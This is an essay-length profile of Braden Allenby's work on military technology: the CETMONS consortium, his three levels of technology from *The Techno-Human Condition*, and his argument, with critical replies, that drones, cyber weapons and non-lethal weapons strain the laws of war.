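# Braden Allenby on Military Technology, Ethics and the Laws of War

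## Allenby, the consortium and the rules of war

Braden R. Allenby is an engineer and lawyer at Arizona State University (ASU) who studies how new technologies affect the societies that adopt them. Much of his work since about 2009 has been about war. He argues that a military technology changes a whole society as well as the way its army fights, that such technologies now change faster than institutions can adapt, and that the laws of war rest on assumptions that are ceasing to hold. "Laws of war" is his usual term for the treaties and customs on when and how states may fight. He was the founding chair of the Consortium for Emerging Technologies, Military Operations, and National Security (CETMONS), which from 2009 brought together engineers, ethicists, lawyers and military officers to study robots, enhanced soldiers, cyber conflict and other new means of war.

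Allenby was an engineer officer in the US Army from 1972 to 1975, then took a law degree at the University of Virginia. His Arizona State University staff profile, *Braden Allenby*, also lists a master's in economics and, in 1992, a doctorate in environmental sciences from Rutgers University. By then he was working for the telephone company AT&T. According to *Allenby's inquiry*, from ASU's Fulton School of Engineering, he spent more than two decades there, in posts that included senior environmental counsel and vice president for environment, health and safety. He moved to ASU in 2004 to teach engineering, ethics and law.

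Most of what Allenby published before 2009 concerns industrial ecology (the study of how materials and energy pass through an industrial economy) and the engineering of a planet that people already shape. He asks where a military technology goes once the army has it, a habit that seems to come from environmental engineering, where people ask where a product goes once the customer has finished with it.

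Allenby was also sceptical of inherited ethics before he began studying weapons. Peter French, the philosopher who directed ASU's Lincoln Center for Applied Ethics, told the engineering school that Allenby was showing the "inadequacies" of ethical theories handed down from the Enlightenment, at least for problems in an unstable, technology-driven world. French was a close colleague whose centre would soon manage the consortium, so his remark is better evidence of what Allenby was attempting than of whether he had succeeded.

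### The consortium

ASU announced the consortium, chaired by Allenby and managed by the Lincoln Center, on 15 October 2009. The announcement, *Organization analyzes how new war weapons will impact society* (2009), lists three outside partners: the Georgia Institute of Technology's Mobile Robot Lab, the US Naval Academy's Stockdale Center, and Case Western Reserve University's Inamori International Center for Ethics and Excellence. Allenby held a fellowship at the Naval Academy that year. From the start, the consortium also included researchers from California Polytechnic University, the Brookings Institution, the Department of Defense, which buys weapons, and General Dynamics, which builds them.

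The members worked in ten "thrust groups", of which ASU named five. One dealt with robots, international law and governance. A second covered political theory and asked how new military technologies affect democracy and relations between state and society. "Enhanced Warfighters" covered human enhancement, the use of drugs, devices, genetics or surgery to raise a person's abilities above their normal level. Its scholars were looking at ways to keep soldiers awake longer and to stop them ageing. The other two studied non-lethal weapons and military genetics, including the ethics of research on human subjects. Each group was to write grant proposals, scenarios and case studies. Allenby, the ASU professor Joel Garreau and others would then try to work out what the results meant for military operations and national security as a whole.

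The robotics group brought together people from a wide range of professions. *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots*, a joint article by members of the group, was published in 2011 and had eleven authors, Marchant and Allenby among them. They included law professors, philosophers, a roboticist, a retired brigadier general and a Navy lawyer who worked on arms control.

Allenby saw a need for such a body because, as he said in 2009, "There is no place in government that is focused on these issues," meaning the effects of military technology when it flows back into civil society. In his account, the armed forces study only what a new device does for fighting. People whose only job is to win the battle have no reason to study its later effects. His example was an insect-sized robot that could both spy and kill. An army develops it for use abroad, and the technology then reaches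 police forces and private buyers at home, where it threatens privacy. A public backlash may in turn stop the army from using a device that it needs.

"No place in government" was probably too strong. Jonathan Moreno, a bioethicist who spoke alongside Allenby at a meeting in 2012, was by then on a Defense Intelligence Agency committee on potentially disruptive technologies and had worked for three presidential advisory commissions. Parts of the government were at least considering related questions. But a committee on disruptive technologies would not necessarily consider how American weapons research affects American civilians, and Moreno's example does not contradict Allenby's narrower point that the military had no habit of looking so far ahead.

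The consortium stayed active for at least five years. Naval Postgraduate School staff described a three-day workshop that the ethicist George Lucas organised one August in Monterey, California. The defence analyst John Arquilla gave the keynote on just and unjust cyber wars and emphasised how hard it is to identify an attacker. In September 2014 the consortium held a conference at Case Western Reserve on autonomous weapons, cyber warfare, military genomics and non-lethal weapons. The posted programme reserved the following morning for a membership meeting and for the thrust groups, so the original structure was still in place (CETMONS, 2014).

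By 2014, Allenby no longer ran the consortium. Newswise's *Case Western Reserve University conference examines international law and ethics issues* names Maxwell Mehlman, a law professor at Case Western Reserve, as its director that year. Mehlman did not hold the post for long either. In *Introduction*, their foreword to the conference papers, Mehlman and Vallejo (2015) describe the consortium as one "which I then directed".

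The consortium is harder to trace after that. By 2017 Allenby was doing his work on military ethics through the Center on the Future of War, a joint venture of ASU and the Washington think tank New America. ASU News' *Looking at war, technology and identity from a moral perspective* (2017) describes his part in the center's study of moral injury, the lasting distress of soldiers whose experience of war has damaged their sense of themselves as moral people. Neither that article nor his later biography at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists mentions the consortium. The Lincoln Center shifted its focus to humane technology, as ASU News' *Lincoln Center for Applied Ethics announces new director* reports.

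There is some evidence that the consortium was still active in November 2022, when ASU's Fulton Schools' *What you need to know about this age of civilizational conflict* (2022) credited Allenby with a "leading role" in it. But the item reports no meeting, publication or project by the consortium, and the phrase may come from an old biography. Most likely, the consortium lapsed some time after 2014 and its subjects moved elsewhere at ASU, though nobody seems to have announced a closure. According to ASU News' *ASU-led conference underscores the changing nature of war*, the first large conference of the university's Future of War project covered autonomous weapons, the laws of war, synthetic biology and cyber attacks, which is close to the consortium's old agenda.

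### The mission statement

Allenby wrote a three-paragraph statement of the consortium's purpose. It opens *The Science, Technology, and Ethics of National Security* (2012), the programme of a one-day meeting at Tufts University on robotics, neuroscience, cyber systems and governance. The statement contains most of the views he later defended at length.

Allenby begins with the link between war and invention. War can threaten a society's existence, and a new technology can give an immediate advantage to whoever has it first. Armies under that pressure fund and adopt new devices quickly, so military competition tends to speed up both innovation and its spread.

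Allenby also claims that a technology powerful enough to interest an army is often powerful enough to disrupt society more broadly. He gives three possible cases. Sensors and insect robots that gather intelligence in a war zone might later be used to gather it at home. A "telepathic" helmet that lets members of a small unit communicate by thought might be turned into a device for detecting what civilians are thinking. Treatments for soldiers might give a selected part of the population much longer lives. He expects similar disruption within the armed forces, affecting their culture and organisation as much as their operations.

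In the third and most ambitious step, Allenby writes that accelerating technology is also destabilising the institutions on which armies depend, particularly the nation-state and the idea of war as a public rather than a private activity. This matters for the laws of war because they mostly address states. If private companies and loose networks can wage war too, rules that governments negotiated with one another may not cover many of the people fighting.

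Allenby ends the statement with his belief that people can still respond "rationally, responsibly, and ethically", however complex and unpredictable the situation, and he gives this belief as the reason for founding the consortium. He offers no argument for it there. In their 2011 book *The Techno-Human Condition*, he and Daniel Sarewitz try to explain how anyone can act well inside a system that nobody fully understands.

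The statement's first step is also open to objection, because technology moves from civilians to armies as well. Cheap drones and much of artificial intelligence came to armies from commercial firms. Allenby knew this. In *Emerging Technologies and the Laws of War*, his slides for a talk on 20 May 2013, Allenby (2013) drew the flow between military and civilian life as an arrow with a head at each end, and compared military aids to soldiers' thinking with self-driving cars. The two-way flow strengthens, if anything, his case for studying the wider effects, but it weakens the suggestion that war is the main driver of technology.

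The statement also serves the military's interests. Allenby wants to understand these technologies in order to "enhance long-term military advantage and security", and he counts a cultural backlash among the dangers because it could hamper the armed forces. The consortium's members wanted the military to look further ahead, partly for its own good, rather than to disarm.

### The laws of war in outline

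The same May 2013 slides open with a summary of the rules that Allenby thinks are under strain, sorted under three Latin headings. The two traditional ones are *jus ad bellum*, which covers when it is just to start a war, and *jus in bello*, which covers how it is just to fight one. He adds *jus post bellum*, which covers what makes a just settlement afterwards, but does not go into detail. International humanitarian law is the part of the laws of war that governs conduct during armed conflict.

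A simple case shows how the rules fit together. One state invades another, and the defenders learn that the invaders keep artillery shells in a depot on the edge of a town, across the road from a row of houses. The defenders must decide whether the rules allow them to bomb the depot.

*Jus ad bellum* governs whether they may fight at all. Allenby lists six conditions. The state needs a just cause, which means defending itself or others, usually against an attack or the threat of one. It needs a right intention, a condition he traces to St Augustine, so a government that uses an invasion as a pretext to seize a neighbour's oilfields fails even if its cause is good. A proper authority must declare the war publicly. War must be the last resort, after other means have failed or plainly would fail. There must be some probability of success. Finally, the war must be proportionate, meaning that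 its expected harm must not outweigh the wrong it is meant to put right. The defenders in the example easily meet most of these conditions because the invasion is already under way.

*Jus in bello*, the rules on how a war may be fought, applies to both sides whether or not their cause is just, so the invaders' gunners have the same duties as the defenders' pilots. The first test is military necessity, which means the strike must serve a real military objective, such as destroying a depot full of shells. The second is distinction, which Allenby also calls discrimination. Soldiers may aim at combatants and military objects like the depot, but not at civilians or their houses.

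The pilots know the blast will probably kill people in the houses. Allenby brings in the doctrine of double effect, an old idea in moral philosophy about acts that have both a good and a bad result. An attack may go ahead despite foreseeable harm to civilians if it is otherwise permissible and the harm is a side effect, neither the attackers' aim nor their means. Suppose the strike on the depot would kill five residents, while bombing the houses instead would also kill five and frighten the depot's workers so badly that they fled and the guns fell silent. The deaths and the military gain are the same in both cases, but the strike on the depot may be lawful while bombing the houses never is, because it works by killing civilians.

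Proportionality then limits what double effect allows. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the test is whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". If the shells are for an assault the next morning, a commander might reasonably accept some risk to the houses. If the depot holds a few rusting rifles, the same risk is too much. The rule doesn't set how many lives a depot is worth, so the commander must judge before the attack, from what he or she knows or should know, and two careful officers could disagree. This test differs from proportionality in *jus ad bellum*, which applies to the war as a whole.

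Allenby also includes a ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering and on methods evil in themselves, such as mass rape. On his reading, the rule of distinction has the odd consequence that pilots may kill residents as collateral damage but may not first target them with a non-lethal weapon, such as one that causes a burning sensation, to drive them out of their houses and save their lives.

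His list mixes law with moral philosophy. Last resort, right intention and probability of success belong to the just war tradition. A lawyer asked whether a war was legal would turn first to the United Nations Charter, which permits force in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authority. Necessity, distinction and proportionality in the conduct of war are binding law, while double effect is more a way of reasoning that helps explain them. Allenby himself separates law from philosophy when he discusses the "supreme emergency" exemption. Some thinkers hold that a victim of aggression on the verge of defeat and humanitarian disaster may set aside *jus in bello*. He cites Britain in the Second World War, which prepared to use poison gas against an invasion and began bombing German cities, but he notes that the exemption is not written into international law. The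 mixture matters for his larger argument because a new weapon can make a treaty out of date, and evidence that it has done so is not yet evidence against the moral principle behind the treaty.

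## Technology as a system and the three levels

Allenby's case against the laws of war depends on his view of what a technology is. He explains that view at length in "The Implications of Emerging Technologies for Just War Theory", the opening essay of *The Applied Ethics of Emerging Military and Security Technologies*, a collection he edited. He and Daniel Sarewitz, an ASU professor of science and society, turned it into a three-level scheme in *The Techno-Human Condition* (2011).

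### The railroad

Allenby treats a technology as a system with social, economic, institutional and psychological parts as well as physical ones. A powerful new system upsets the institutions around it, and people who stand to lose from it resist. He thinks it is "essentially impossible" to predict how the system will develop, because all its parts keep adjusting to one another. People can still prepare by writing scenarios and playing war games, which let them explore several possible futures and make their institutions quicker to adapt.

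He also qualifies what he wrote in the consortium's mission statement. War speeds up invention, but the military also slows new technology down, because armies are conservative and experiments in combat are costly. To illustrate disruption within the armed forces, he gives the example of an air force led by pilots that has to make room for recruits who fly drones well because they grew up playing video games.

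His main example is the nineteenth-century railroad. Trains on a shared network had to run on the same time, so standard time developed alongside them. Operators needed the telegraph to send signals down the line, and its wires followed the track. Cheap transport of bulk goods let a factory supply a whole country, and national trusts in sugar, tobacco, oil and steel followed. Railroad companies needed far more capital than mills, and they divided office work among specialists as factories had divided manual work, which helped create the modern large firm. Passengers complained that they felt like packages. Railroads were also the reason Chicago grew where it did.

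Allenby's military example is Prussia, which he describes as a minor state in 1815 (historians usually count it as the weakest of the great powers). When revolts broke out in 1848, the Prussian army rushed troops between trouble spots by rail, and leaders such as Helmuth von Moltke saw the military potential of trains. Prussia then built a rail network for both trade and war, with commercial wagons that could also carry soldiers, horses and supplies, and its officers included the lines in their war plans. The rulers of Austria and Russia held back railroad development because they feared it would threaten the feudal order. In 1866 Prussia surprised the Austrians by moving 197,000 men and 55,000 horses to the front by rail, and defeated them at Königgrätz.

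Railroads were only part of the reason for the victory. Allenby also credits the needle gun, perhaps the most advanced rifle in Europe, along with better training and Moltke's command. The case is good evidence that a technology's effects spread far beyond its purpose, but it fits less well with his claim about prediction. Austria's rulers expected railroads to disturb a feudal society, and Allenby's account of what railroads did elsewhere suggests they had reason to. Prussian officers expected a well-designed network to help them mass an army, and it did. Foreseeing all the effects Allenby lists, from standard time to Chicago, would have been much harder.

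### Levels I, II and III

*We've made a world we cannot control* (Allenby and Sarewitz, 2011) presented the three levels in New Scientist two months after the Fukushima nuclear disaster. Opponents were calling nuclear power insanely risky, while supporters were promising safer reactors. Allenby and Sarewitz thought the quarrel made little sense because neither side distinguished between levels of complexity.

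At Level I, a technology is a tool that does a job. A nuclear reactor is complicated, but its job is simply to supply steady electricity. Engineers can judge how well it does that by studying the reactor.

At Level II, the technology is part of a network. The reactor feeds a grid, and the grid is connected to networks for manufacturing, transport and communication. A hospital can lose power because a line has failed a hundred miles away, even if the reactor is running perfectly.

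At Level III, the technology is part of a changing human and natural world that nobody fully understands. Nuclear power at this level interacts with the movement of tectonic plates, the fear of climate change and the demand for higher living standards. After Fukushima, the German government decided to close its reactors sooner although none of them had failed, a decision nobody would have predicted by studying a German reactor's cooling system.

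Ordinary planning and ethics assume that people can trace an action to its results. Allenby and Sarewitz accept this assumption at Level I. At Level II, they write, the tools that rest on it "apply only weakly", and at Level III they "can be more harmful than helpful". The harm comes from misplaced confidence. In *Humanity+?*, a 2013 review of the book, Lake illustrates this with vaccines. Preventing a disease is a Level I problem, and vaccines do it better than any rival method. That success might lead someone to expect genetic selection of children to end racial discrimination by removing racial differences. But the selection would not change the social causes of discrimination, and it would have other effects that nobody could predict.

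The title *The Techno-Human Condition* comes from the same idea. It refers to the state of living with technologies that people make and are changed by, but cannot fully understand or control. In a review of the book, Žáčková writes that technology at Level III has become the environment in which people live rather than a problem to solve, and that people and technology keep changing each other.

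*The Techno-Human Condition* acknowledges that the borders between the levels are vague. Lake puts the spread of SARS by air travel at Level II, while Harle, in a review of the book for the arts and science journal *Leonardo*, puts the spread of disease by aircraft at Level III. This is a practical difficulty because, under the scheme, planners are meant to trust their methods at one level and distrust them at another. Two ministries that place an epidemic at different levels may therefore disagree on how far to trust a plan for stopping it.

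### An armed drone at each level

An armed drone can illustrate how the scheme applies to a weapon. At Level I, the drone watches a road for hours and fires a missile without putting a pilot at risk. Officers can measure how long it flies, how often it hits and what it costs.

At Level II, the drone depends on satellite links, airfields, intelligence analysts and a crew who may be in Nevada. If the analysts identify the wrong man, the missile will kill him however accurate it is. This network also includes institutions. Allenby (2014), in *Dual Use Dilemmas in Emerging Technology Assessment*, pointed out that an army, a spy agency, a private firm or a terrorist group can fly the same aircraft, each under different laws and norms.

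Level III includes what others do once drone strikes have become normal. In 2015 Pakistan, where the United States had been carrying out such strikes for years, used its own drone for a targeted killing. It had converted the Burraq, a domestically built surveillance aircraft, to carry a missile. A commentary in Fortune (2015) treated the strike as proof that the Obama administration had underestimated the risk that other governments would follow its example. Militants have since acquired drones too. RSIS's *The Evolution and Implications of Militant Drones' Diffusion into Pakistan's Threat Landscape* cites police figures of more than 100 militant drone strikes in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa province in the first half of 2026.

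Those figures do not show that American strikes led to the militants' strikes. Cheap commercial drones might have reached the militants anyway, and *The drone revolution?* argues that the impact of drones depends largely on the society and politics around them. At Level III, it is very hard to say which later events the drone caused. Allenby accepts this. In *It's Impossible To Predict* (Slate, 2011), his contribution to a debate on human enhancement, he asked whether combat drones in Afghanistan and Pakistan were good or bad, and said that such questions generally have no rigorous answer.

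### "Killer Apps" and the invasion of Iraq

Allenby and Sarewitz apply the levels to war in the chapter "Killer Apps". The book's military examples include cyborg insects, telepathic helmets and lethal autonomous robots, which can use lethal force without human control or intervention. The consortium was studying much the same devices.

According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Techno-Human Condition* (2011), Allenby and Sarewitz argue that the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 involved confusing "technological dominance and military power at Level I" with national security at Level III. American forces took Baghdad in about three weeks, so the weapons worked at Level I. Whether Americans became safer depended on Iraqi politics, the neighbouring states and the insurgents who appeared later, none of which better missiles could settle. Allenby and Sarewitz find a similar "category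 confusion" in the American response to terrorism.

The charge is persuasive, but it can be made without the three levels. Strategists have long distinguished winning battles from winning wars. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an article on unmanned warfare, notes that many scholars since the start of the war in Afghanistan have warned of the hubris that comes with technological superiority. Allenby and Sarewitz add an explanation of why capable people keep making the mistake. People design, use and judge technology at Levels I and II, where they can cope with the complexity, and dismiss what happens at Level III as "unintended consequences".

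In his 2014 slides, Allenby applied this to how armies choose equipment. He wrote that they adopt a technology for its Level I effects, although the effects at Levels II and III are "just as real, if inchoate". This narrow view had persuaded him that the consortium was needed. He argued that outsiders seldom correct it because much of the technology is secret, military projects are hard to criticise, and security has outranked other values since the attacks of 11 September 2001. He offers no survey of purchases, so the claim is plausible but unproven.

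### Acceleration and prediction

Allenby often says that technological change is accelerating. He assumes this in the just war essay, and in Slate he described "rapid and accelerating technological evolution" as already here. He comes closest to an argument in his 2013 slides, where he says that armies want to project power without casualties and need machines because labour is getting scarcer. He adds that states can't know which weapons will matter, so each has to prepare against all of them. He also says that rival powers compete for cultural dominance through technology, and that human attention has become the slowest part of systems overloaded with information. These are good reasons to expect heavy investment to continue, but none of them shows that the pace of change is increasing.

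The history in Allenby's essay does not show that technological change is accelerating. He draws on the theory of long waves, in which economies expand around one cluster of technologies at a time. He dates the wave of railroads and steam from about 1840 to 1890, steel and electricity from 1890 to 1930, and cars, oil and aviation from 1930 to 1990. Those waves last about 50, 40 and 60 years, so they are not getting shorter. But he warns that the literature is not exact about the dates, and they are too rough to prove that change was steady.

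Allenby's evidence shows that technological change is large, and he may well be right that it is also speeding up. His argument about law doesn't depend on acceleration, because a treaty falls behind if weapons change faster than governments can renegotiate it, even when the weapons change at a constant rate.

His claim about prediction is easier to test, because researchers have checked old forecasts against events. In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) examined several authors' 1990s forecasts of military technology in 2020, including unmanned systems, guns, missiles and electronic warfare. Their later summary for the NATO Defense College, *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), put the accuracy at 76% or better, depending on what counts as an accurate forecast. Both had held senior posts at the US Army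 Research Laboratory, so they may have had some professional stake in forecasting.

Other studies found forecasts to be less accurate. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) found that fewer than half had arrived by then. In computing and communications, about 80% had arrived, because steady trends in cost and capability were already visible in 1967. Fye (2013) found that forecasts over shorter periods and those based on quantitative methods were more accurate.

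Predicting devices, then, is far from "essentially impossible", but these studies mostly concern Level I, which covers whether a machine will exist and work. They don't refute Allenby's claim as it applies to a technology's wider effects, since someone can predict a machine correctly without foreseeing those effects. His example in Slate is Gottlieb Daimler, who built a new engine in 1885 and could hardly have worried about climate change or the politics of Middle Eastern oil.

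### Can Level III guide a decision?

In his 2014 slides, Allenby tried to turn the levels into policy with a table on cyborg insects. At Level I, soldiers fighting an insurgency use the insects to reduce harm to civilians, and he recommends adopting them. At Level II, the authorities use them at home against terrorists and later against ordinary criminals, and private firms start using them too. He still recommends going ahead, but warns that the technology alone may not achieve its goal. At Level III, he expects less privacy, more power for technology-rich firms, and perhaps a "soft" or "hard" totalitarian state. Here he recommends no action, and notes only that people in power may turn the technology to their own ends and that Levels I and III may be in "fundamental conflict".

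An army that followed the table would buy the insects. Allenby's position in Slate also supports that choice, since he objected there to arguing for "specific actions now based on hypothetical dangers or benefits". The benefits at Level I are usually known when an army makes its choice, while the dangers at Level III stay hypothetical until they happen. If hypothetical dangers cannot justify a decision, armies will nearly always decide on Level I grounds, which is the habit he criticises in them. He also doubts that refusing a technology works, citing Japan, which turned away from gunpowder and could not resist the American warships that forced it open in 1853. But an army can also buy a weapon in small numbers, or with conditions attached, and his example has little bearing on those choices.

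The book drew reviewers from well outside engineering, including the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles (2012), who reviewed it for *Technology and Culture*. The harshest review appeared in Times Higher Education. Its reviewer found the historical examples interesting but the lessons "rather banal", since most of them amount to respecting our own ignorance. The reviewer also saw a similarity to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no planner can know enough to direct a whole economy. Allenby and Sarewitz seemed to extend that doubt to all policy. The reviewer added that the two writers, though very taken with soldiers and war games, lacked the clear objective a soldier would have.

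The comparison with Hayek is only partly fair, because Allenby and Sarewitz still want governments to act. They think democratic institutions, which exist to handle uncertainty and disagreement, are the right foundation for dealing with Level III. According to Žáčková, they favour small, concrete decisions that people can correct later, which is a kind of policymaking.

The missing objective is a more serious fault. Players in a war game cannot judge whether they have done well unless they know what they wanted. Lake, who liked the book's humility, makes a similar complaint. Allenby and Sarewitz advise people to distrust their deepest beliefs the most, and Lake fears that decision-makers who followed this advice would give way to market forces. Allenby's defence, in Slate, is that fixing the future according to present values would be "temporal imperialism". He imagines a zealot of the early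 Enlightenment who stops medicine so that everyone goes on dying by 35, as the zealot believes God intended. This is a fair warning against certainty, but people who buy a weapon shape the future whether or not they admit to having values. The consortium also did have an aim, long-term military advantage.

Jende Andrew Huang, reviewing *The Techno-Human Condition* in *The Humanist*, defends transhumanists, who hope to use technology to take people beyond their biological limits. Allenby and Sarewitz treat them as naive about Level III. Huang replies that transhumanists already know enhancement will have unforeseen consequences and already hold the discussions the book calls for. He is less convincing when he criticises Allenby and Sarewitz for citing *The Religion of Technology* as the work of David Noebel, an evangelical campaigner. The historian David Noble wrote that book, so somebody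 has confused the names. Huang's defence of transhumanists also matters less for war, because a general can buy a drug to keep pilots awake without holding any view about the future of humanity.

Allenby and Sarewitz can answer the charge of banality with some practical advice. They want people with more varied views of the world to help create and assess technologies. They want planners to imagine more futures, with more choices in each, and institutions to keep learning as events unfold. Their models are farmers who hedge against uncertain weather, companies that plan with scenarios, and aircraft carrier crews that build learning into their daily work.

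This advice helps an army decide how to buy a weapon more than whether to buy it. An army considering the cyborg insects might order a few, invite police officers and privacy lawyers to a war game, and set a date for deciding whether to continue, all without predicting anything at Level III. The advice is hardest to follow when problems emerge slowly. In the comparison with aircraft carriers, a carrier's crew lands aircraft day after day and sees at once when something goes wrong, but a weapon's social effects may take decades to appear, often in places where the army that bought it has no reason to look.

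## Why Allenby thinks the laws of war fall short

Allenby thinks new weapons disturb the rules of war as well as society. He and Carolyn Mattick, then a doctoral student in environmental engineering at ASU, made this case for a general audience in *Why We Need New "Rules of War"*, published in Slate in November 2012. Gulf News also ran the article, under the title *Modern wars don't play by the old rules*. Allenby returned to the subject in his May 2013 slides and in *Are new technologies undermining the laws of war?* (2014), for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

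Allenby argues that the laws of war rest on five assumptions: states do the fighting, battlefields have borders, soldiers can tell combatants from civilians, everyone can recognise an attack, and war differs from peace. New weapons and new kinds of fighters and organisations weaken all five. A treaty on drones or cyber weapons would restrict one kind of weapon but leave the assumptions as weak as before. He concludes that governments need to review the whole framework and build institutions that can adapt as war changes.

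### States, battlefields and combatants

According to Allenby and Mattick, the laws of war set out when a country may respond to another country's attack, but do not cover responses to terrorist networks spread across many nations. They add that states are losing their monopoly on military technology, so small groups and even individuals can do far more damage than before.

This is wrong as a description of the law. Article 3, which appears in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, covers armed conflicts that are not between states, and requires humane treatment of anyone who is not fighting or has stopped. In 2006 the US Supreme Court applied it to the conflict with al-Qaeda. Humanitarian law applies to a war with a non-state group if the group is organised and the violence is intense enough. Wars that involve armed groups are very common. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)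 counted more than 120 armed conflicts in 2024, involving more than 60 states and 120 non-state groups, and its report that year on the challenges of contemporary armed conflicts set out how it thinks humanitarian law applies to wars with such groups.

The right to use force against a group in the first place is less settled. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, the rule on self-defence, does not specify who the attacker must be. The day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council recognised the right of self-defence in its resolution condemning them. But in 2004 the International Court of Justice read Article 51 as concerning attacks by one state on another. Lawyers still argue over when a state may strike a group inside a country that did not send it to attack. Allenby and Mattick could fairly have called the law on this point disputed.

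They could also have criticized the law for leaving things out. The ICRC estimates that about 70 armed groups hold detainees, yet the humanitarian law for these wars does not define the grounds or procedures for detaining someone as a security threat. Since 2005 the ICRC has relied on its own guidelines when it discusses detention with the parties. The governments that wrote the treaties left this gap, and new technology did not cause it.

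Allenby and Mattick compare today's private fighters with privateers, the private ships that governments once licensed to raid enemy trade. The comparison partly works against them, because states have restricted private warfare by treaty before, when the European powers agreed to abolish privateering in 1856.

They also mistakenly describe the link between combatant status and a particular physical battlefield as "core" to the existing laws. In a war between states, combatant status depends mainly on membership of the armed forces. The enemy may lawfully attack a soldier in barracks a thousand miles behind the front, and an air force pilot who flies a drone from Nevada is a combatant in Nevada.

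The line between combatants and civilians is under more strain. The ICRC reports that an unprecedented number of civilian hackers now take part in armed conflicts, that armies encourage civilians to collect military information on their phones, and that technology companies sell armed forces services such as cloud computing. It warns that this may undermine the distinction between civilian and military on which humanitarian law depends. Under that law, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers who are in doubt must treat a person as a civilian. But if a woman near a column of tanks is using her phone, a drone operator usually can't tell whether she is reporting the tanks' position or calling her sister. These rules still make sense, but it has become harder to get the facts needed to apply them.

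Allenby and Mattick also worry about "lawfare", in which a group exploits the laws of war against an enemy who obeys them, for instance by storing rockets in a school. The ICRC replies that a party must follow humanitarian law even when its enemy does not, because otherwise each violation would excuse the next. That is a good reason to keep the rule, but it does not reduce the disadvantage to the side that obeys.

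### A drone strike in Peru

Allenby and Mattick imagine a drone, flown from Nevada, that tracks down and kills a terrorist in Peru. They use the case to show how combat now mixes with policing and counterinsurgency, each with its own norms.

A lawyer would probably start with Peru's rights, because the United States needs either Peru's consent or a valid claim of self-defence to send an armed aircraft there. The lawyer would then ask whether the man is part of an armed conflict. Suppose he belongs to an organised group fighting American forces in another country. On one view, he is still part of that conflict while in Peru, and the United States may use the drone to kill him in his sleep. On another view, the rules for police apply because Peru is at peace, and officers may kill him only if necessary to protect life.

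Allenby also thinks it matters who flies the drone, because intelligence agencies and private contractors follow different norms from the armed forces. But the United States is responsible under international law for all three when they act on its behalf, and it cannot avoid humanitarian law by having an intelligence agency fly the drone.

The case therefore shows that lawyers seriously disagree about where a war is taking place. Long-range drones make this disagreement more important because they let a government kill someone in a distant country without risking a team on the ground.

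### Dormant code

Allenby and Mattick ask whether a state that hides malicious software in another's electricity network, but never activates it, has committed an attack that the victim may answer with force. The 2013 slides raise a related problem by contrasting Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, with a "death of a thousand cuts", in which no single injury seems serious enough to count as an attack.

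"Attack" has two legal meanings here. Under the UN Charter, an armed attack gives a state the right to defend itself by force. In humanitarian law, an attack is an act of violence during an armed conflict, and the rules of distinction and proportionality limit it. Dormant code has not yet damaged anything, so most lawyers would probably say it is not an armed attack. The victim could remove the code, protest and retaliate without using force.

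That answer treats the code as spying, like drawing a map of a power station. It looks weaker if the code is more like explosives planted under a bridge. Software can be both at once, because an intruder may be able to use the same hidden access to copy files today and shut down a power station next year. The victim may be unable to find out which the intruder intends. In this case, a new technology has made an old legal distinction harder to apply.

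Lawyers had already worked extensively on such questions. Michael Schmitt, in *Law of Cyber Warfare*, reports that the experts behind the Tallinn Manual, a guide to the law of cyber conflict, agreed unanimously that international law applies in cyberspace. But that left open what the law requires. Gary Solis (2014), in *Cyber Warfare*, noted that no multinational treaty dealt directly with cyber war and that the law lacked norms specific to it.

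Part of that uncertainty remains. According to the ICRC's 2024 report, states disagree over whether disabling a computer system counts as an attack under humanitarian law if nothing physically breaks. If it doesn't count, the most detailed rules protecting civilians would not cover most cyber operations against civilian infrastructure. The ICRC worries that cyber technology is "outpacing normative discussions and developments", which is close to Allenby's complaint. It says states will have to write additional rules if they interpret the existing ones too narrowly. In *Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026), a July statement to a United Nations forum, it also asked governments to consider whether increasingly autonomous cyber tools need further limits.

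The ICRC rejects the claim that the line between war and peace has blurred. Any resort to armed force between states, however brief, starts an international armed conflict, and other hostile acts stay under peacetime law unless they belong to an existing conflict. A hacker who disables a hospital as part of a war violates humanitarian law, but the same act in peacetime would not necessarily start a war. When a case is hard to classify, the ICRC blames poor information rather than unclear law. This is convincing for troops crossing a border but less so for computer code, because states disagree about the law even when they know what the code did.

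### Non-lethal weapons

The slides call non-lethal weapons "mission critical" because soldiers fighting insurgents increasingly do police work. Allenby therefore objects that the defenders in the depot example are not allowed to drive the residents away with a painful beam before bombing.

He is probably right about the rule, though it leaves the defenders other options. The 1977 Additional Protocol forbids attacks on civilians and defines attacks as acts of violence. Leaflets, sirens and telephone calls are not violence, and the Protocol requires an effective warning when circumstances permit. A painful beam is harder to classify. A lawyer could argue that a few seconds of pain without injury is not violence under the Protocol, but few commanders would want to rely on that argument.

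Governments faced a similar problem long before the beam existed. In 1975 President Ford renounced the first use of tear gas in war but kept some exceptions, including one for cases where an enemy hides behind civilians and the gas could reduce civilian deaths. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention permits tear gas for law enforcement but bans it as a method of warfare. Many lawyers therefore doubt that the American exception is still lawful.

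There is also a good reason for a strict rule. If soldiers could hurt civilians for the civilians' own good, a commander who wanted to empty a village could call the operation a rescue. People in pain might also run into the line of fire. Even so, the rule could lead to deaths in the case Allenby describes, and states could reasonably consider a narrow exception with safeguards, which wouldn't require rebuilding the laws of war.

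### Treaties on single weapons

Allenby and Mattick grant that new treaties on cyber conflict, drones or lethal autonomous robots might be useful as a "learning experience", but they regard such treaties as patches on a framework that has already failed.

The history of poison gas gives Allenby's view some support. In 1899 several governments agreed not to use projectiles meant to spread asphyxiating gas. In 1915, at Ypres, the German army released chlorine from cylinders instead of firing it in shells. The 1899 agreement covered only one means of delivery and had done little to stop gas warfare. States responded with a wider ban on use in 1925 and, in 1993, a convention that also prohibits making and stockpiling chemical weapons.

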